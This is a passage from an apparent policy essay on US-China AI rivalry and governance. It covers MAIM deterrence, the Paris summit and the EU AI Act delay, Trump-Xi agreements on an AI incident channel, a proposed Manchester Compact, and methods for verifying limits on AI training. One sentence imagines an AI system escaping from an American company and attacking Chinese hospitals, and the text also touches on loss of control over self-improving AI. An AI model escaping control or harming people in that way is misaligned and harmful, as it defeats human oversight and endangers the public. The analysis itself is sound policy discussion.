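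In a 2025 reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend MAIM against the alternatives. Red lines in nuclear deterrence have often been vague too, and governments still took them seriously. But those governments knew a nuclear attack would be a catastrophe. A threat to bomb data centres is believable only if leaders think the first state to reach superintelligence will dominate the others. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would prevent such dominance, the threat is much less believable. Leaders who are convinced he is wrong have more reason both to attack and to race.

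MAIM could also make the security dilemma worse, because a state that fears sabotage will want to hide its data centres or spread them out. It would then be harder for its rival to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

### Paris, London and Brussels

Race framing has spread to governments that have little chance of building superintelligence first. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023. According to Triolo, the process that the summit began made good progress for 18 months, as governments founded safety institutes and began working with the leading companies to test their models.

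At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, French President Emmanuel Macron presented about €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, rejected the idea that Europe was too late, saying that "the AI race is far from being over", and announced a plan to raise €200 billion. Both leaders openly wanted to avoid falling behind, but they feared losing industry and independence, and neither warned of a rival's superintelligence.

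About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security, objections that concerned omissions from the declaration rather than losing a race. The Chinese delegation also used the summit to present its new network of AI safety organisations at a closed meeting, which Triolo attended.

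Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He presented the change mainly as a way to protect the public, and as part of the government's plan for economic growth. He did not cite fear of falling behind. He may have wanted to please the Trump administration, which disliked the word "safety", but that is speculation. The institute continued its work on the most dangerous models under the new name.

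The European Union has been more open about its worries. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Rules for AI inside products such as medical devices would move from August 2027 to August 2028. The most specific reason the Commission gave was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

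It also presented the delay as part of a campaign to make Europe more competitive. That campaign followed a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, which warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in innovation. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. Fear of falling behind was therefore a stated reason for the delay, though late standards would have caused problems for companies anyway.

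The proposal left in place the Act's separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The delayed rules mostly concern discrimination, product safety and similar harms, so the delay has little to do with who reaches superintelligence first.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi first agreed to new AI talks in Beijing in May 2026. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, China announced the agreement, but the American government issued no similar statement at the time. When American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September, both governments at first treated the idea as a trick. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese leaders and state media called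 Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

Xi visited Washington later that month. On the day they met, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Ghobrial (2026) in *AI arms race takes centre stage*. Trump's position was unusual, and Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts it even with Xi's.

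The United States and China still agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. They also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but they set no limit on the AI either country could build.

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", for AI in general, but the Chinese government calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its text.

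In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

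This goes beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But by Bessent's account it applies to "major" operations, and a person given ten seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation is involved without really deciding anything. It also restricts how armies use AI but doesn't limit how capable companies make it. Trump told reporters that he and Xi favoured guardrails at least at a "minimal level". Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026).

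Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that large disagreements over chips remained. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times, had predicted that the talks would produce only "toothless" clauses because Washington would not give way on the export controls that China cared about most.

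An incident channel can still be useful. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese hospitals, a quick and believable explanation might stop China from treating it as an act of war. But the channel only works if the other government answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

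In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled partly on talks that the American and Chinese navies have held since the 1990s. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' approval will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, define thresholds and follow up. The American centre that tests models would be an obvious participant, though companies don't have to cooperate with it.

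### The Manchester Compact and joint research

On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office, he called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. In 2027, Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wants to use that position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

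The independent checks would go further than anything Trump and Xi have agreed. Whether the checks reduce the pressure to race will depend on who carries them out and what happens when a developer fails one. The G20 works by consensus, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how much its two most important members disagreed in November. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the negotiations stall, Britain could be left without either international principles or a law of its own.

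The United States and China have some common ground. Before the September talks, both signed a set of G20 principles on emerging technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggests smaller steps in which experts could compare methods for testing models, agree on terms, and rehearse what each government would do if a malfunction looked like an attack.

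Joint research on AI safety risks producing methods that also make AI more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues compare areas of safety research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) by asking whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose secrets or give a rival opportunities to do harm. They find that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable. Such research would be useful even to governments that dislike each other, because neither would have to take a method on trust if its own scientists had helped design it.

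### What inspectors would have to detect

A verified limit on AI would reduce the pressure to race more than a hotline could. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are, whether anyone is using them to train a forbidden model, and whether a company is automating AI research beyond the agreed limit. They would also have to look for secret data centres.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues examine ten ways to verify compliance with international AI agreements in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Some work from a distance, using satellite images, records of energy use and customs data. Others require access to data centres, chip factories or developers' offices, or chips that report their own location or use. Whistleblowers could reveal what the other methods miss.

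Chips are the easiest part of AI development to monitor because few companies can make the best ones, and large data centres use a great deal of power. Monitoring how the chips are used is much harder. In their chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart would also learn military and commercial secrets.

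Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. Leading states and companies would form a "cartel" that required military systems to have distinctive hardware, watermarks or safety protocols, and companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. This might make a crisis easier to manage, but it would do little about loss of control, because a civilian laboratory could build a dangerous superintelligence while following every rule about weapons.

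Better algorithms weaken limits on hardware every year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance with language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a forbidden model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four. If automated research doubled the pace of improvement, it would need about 1,600 in two years and about 24 in four.

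The real decline might be slower, because a limit on chips would also restrict the experiments that lead to better algorithms. But it could not stop algorithmic progress completely, so a permanent limit would have to become stricter over time.

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, drafted an international agreement that would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report. The agreement would also require owners to register clusters of more than 16 top-end chips, and it would restrict research into better algorithms. The research restrictions would be hard to enforce because an algorithm can fit in a short file or in a researcher's memory, so inspectors would have to rely heavily on interviews, whistleblowers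 and access to laboratories. Governments would be asking scientists to accept controls that most countries now reserve for work on weapons.

Inspections would need to catch serious violations early enough for the other side to respond, but they would not need to catch every violation. Automated research shortens the time available. If inspectors visit a laboratory every three months, a company that cheats between visits can gain three months of progress at the ordinary pace, or fifteen months' worth if automation makes its research five times faster.
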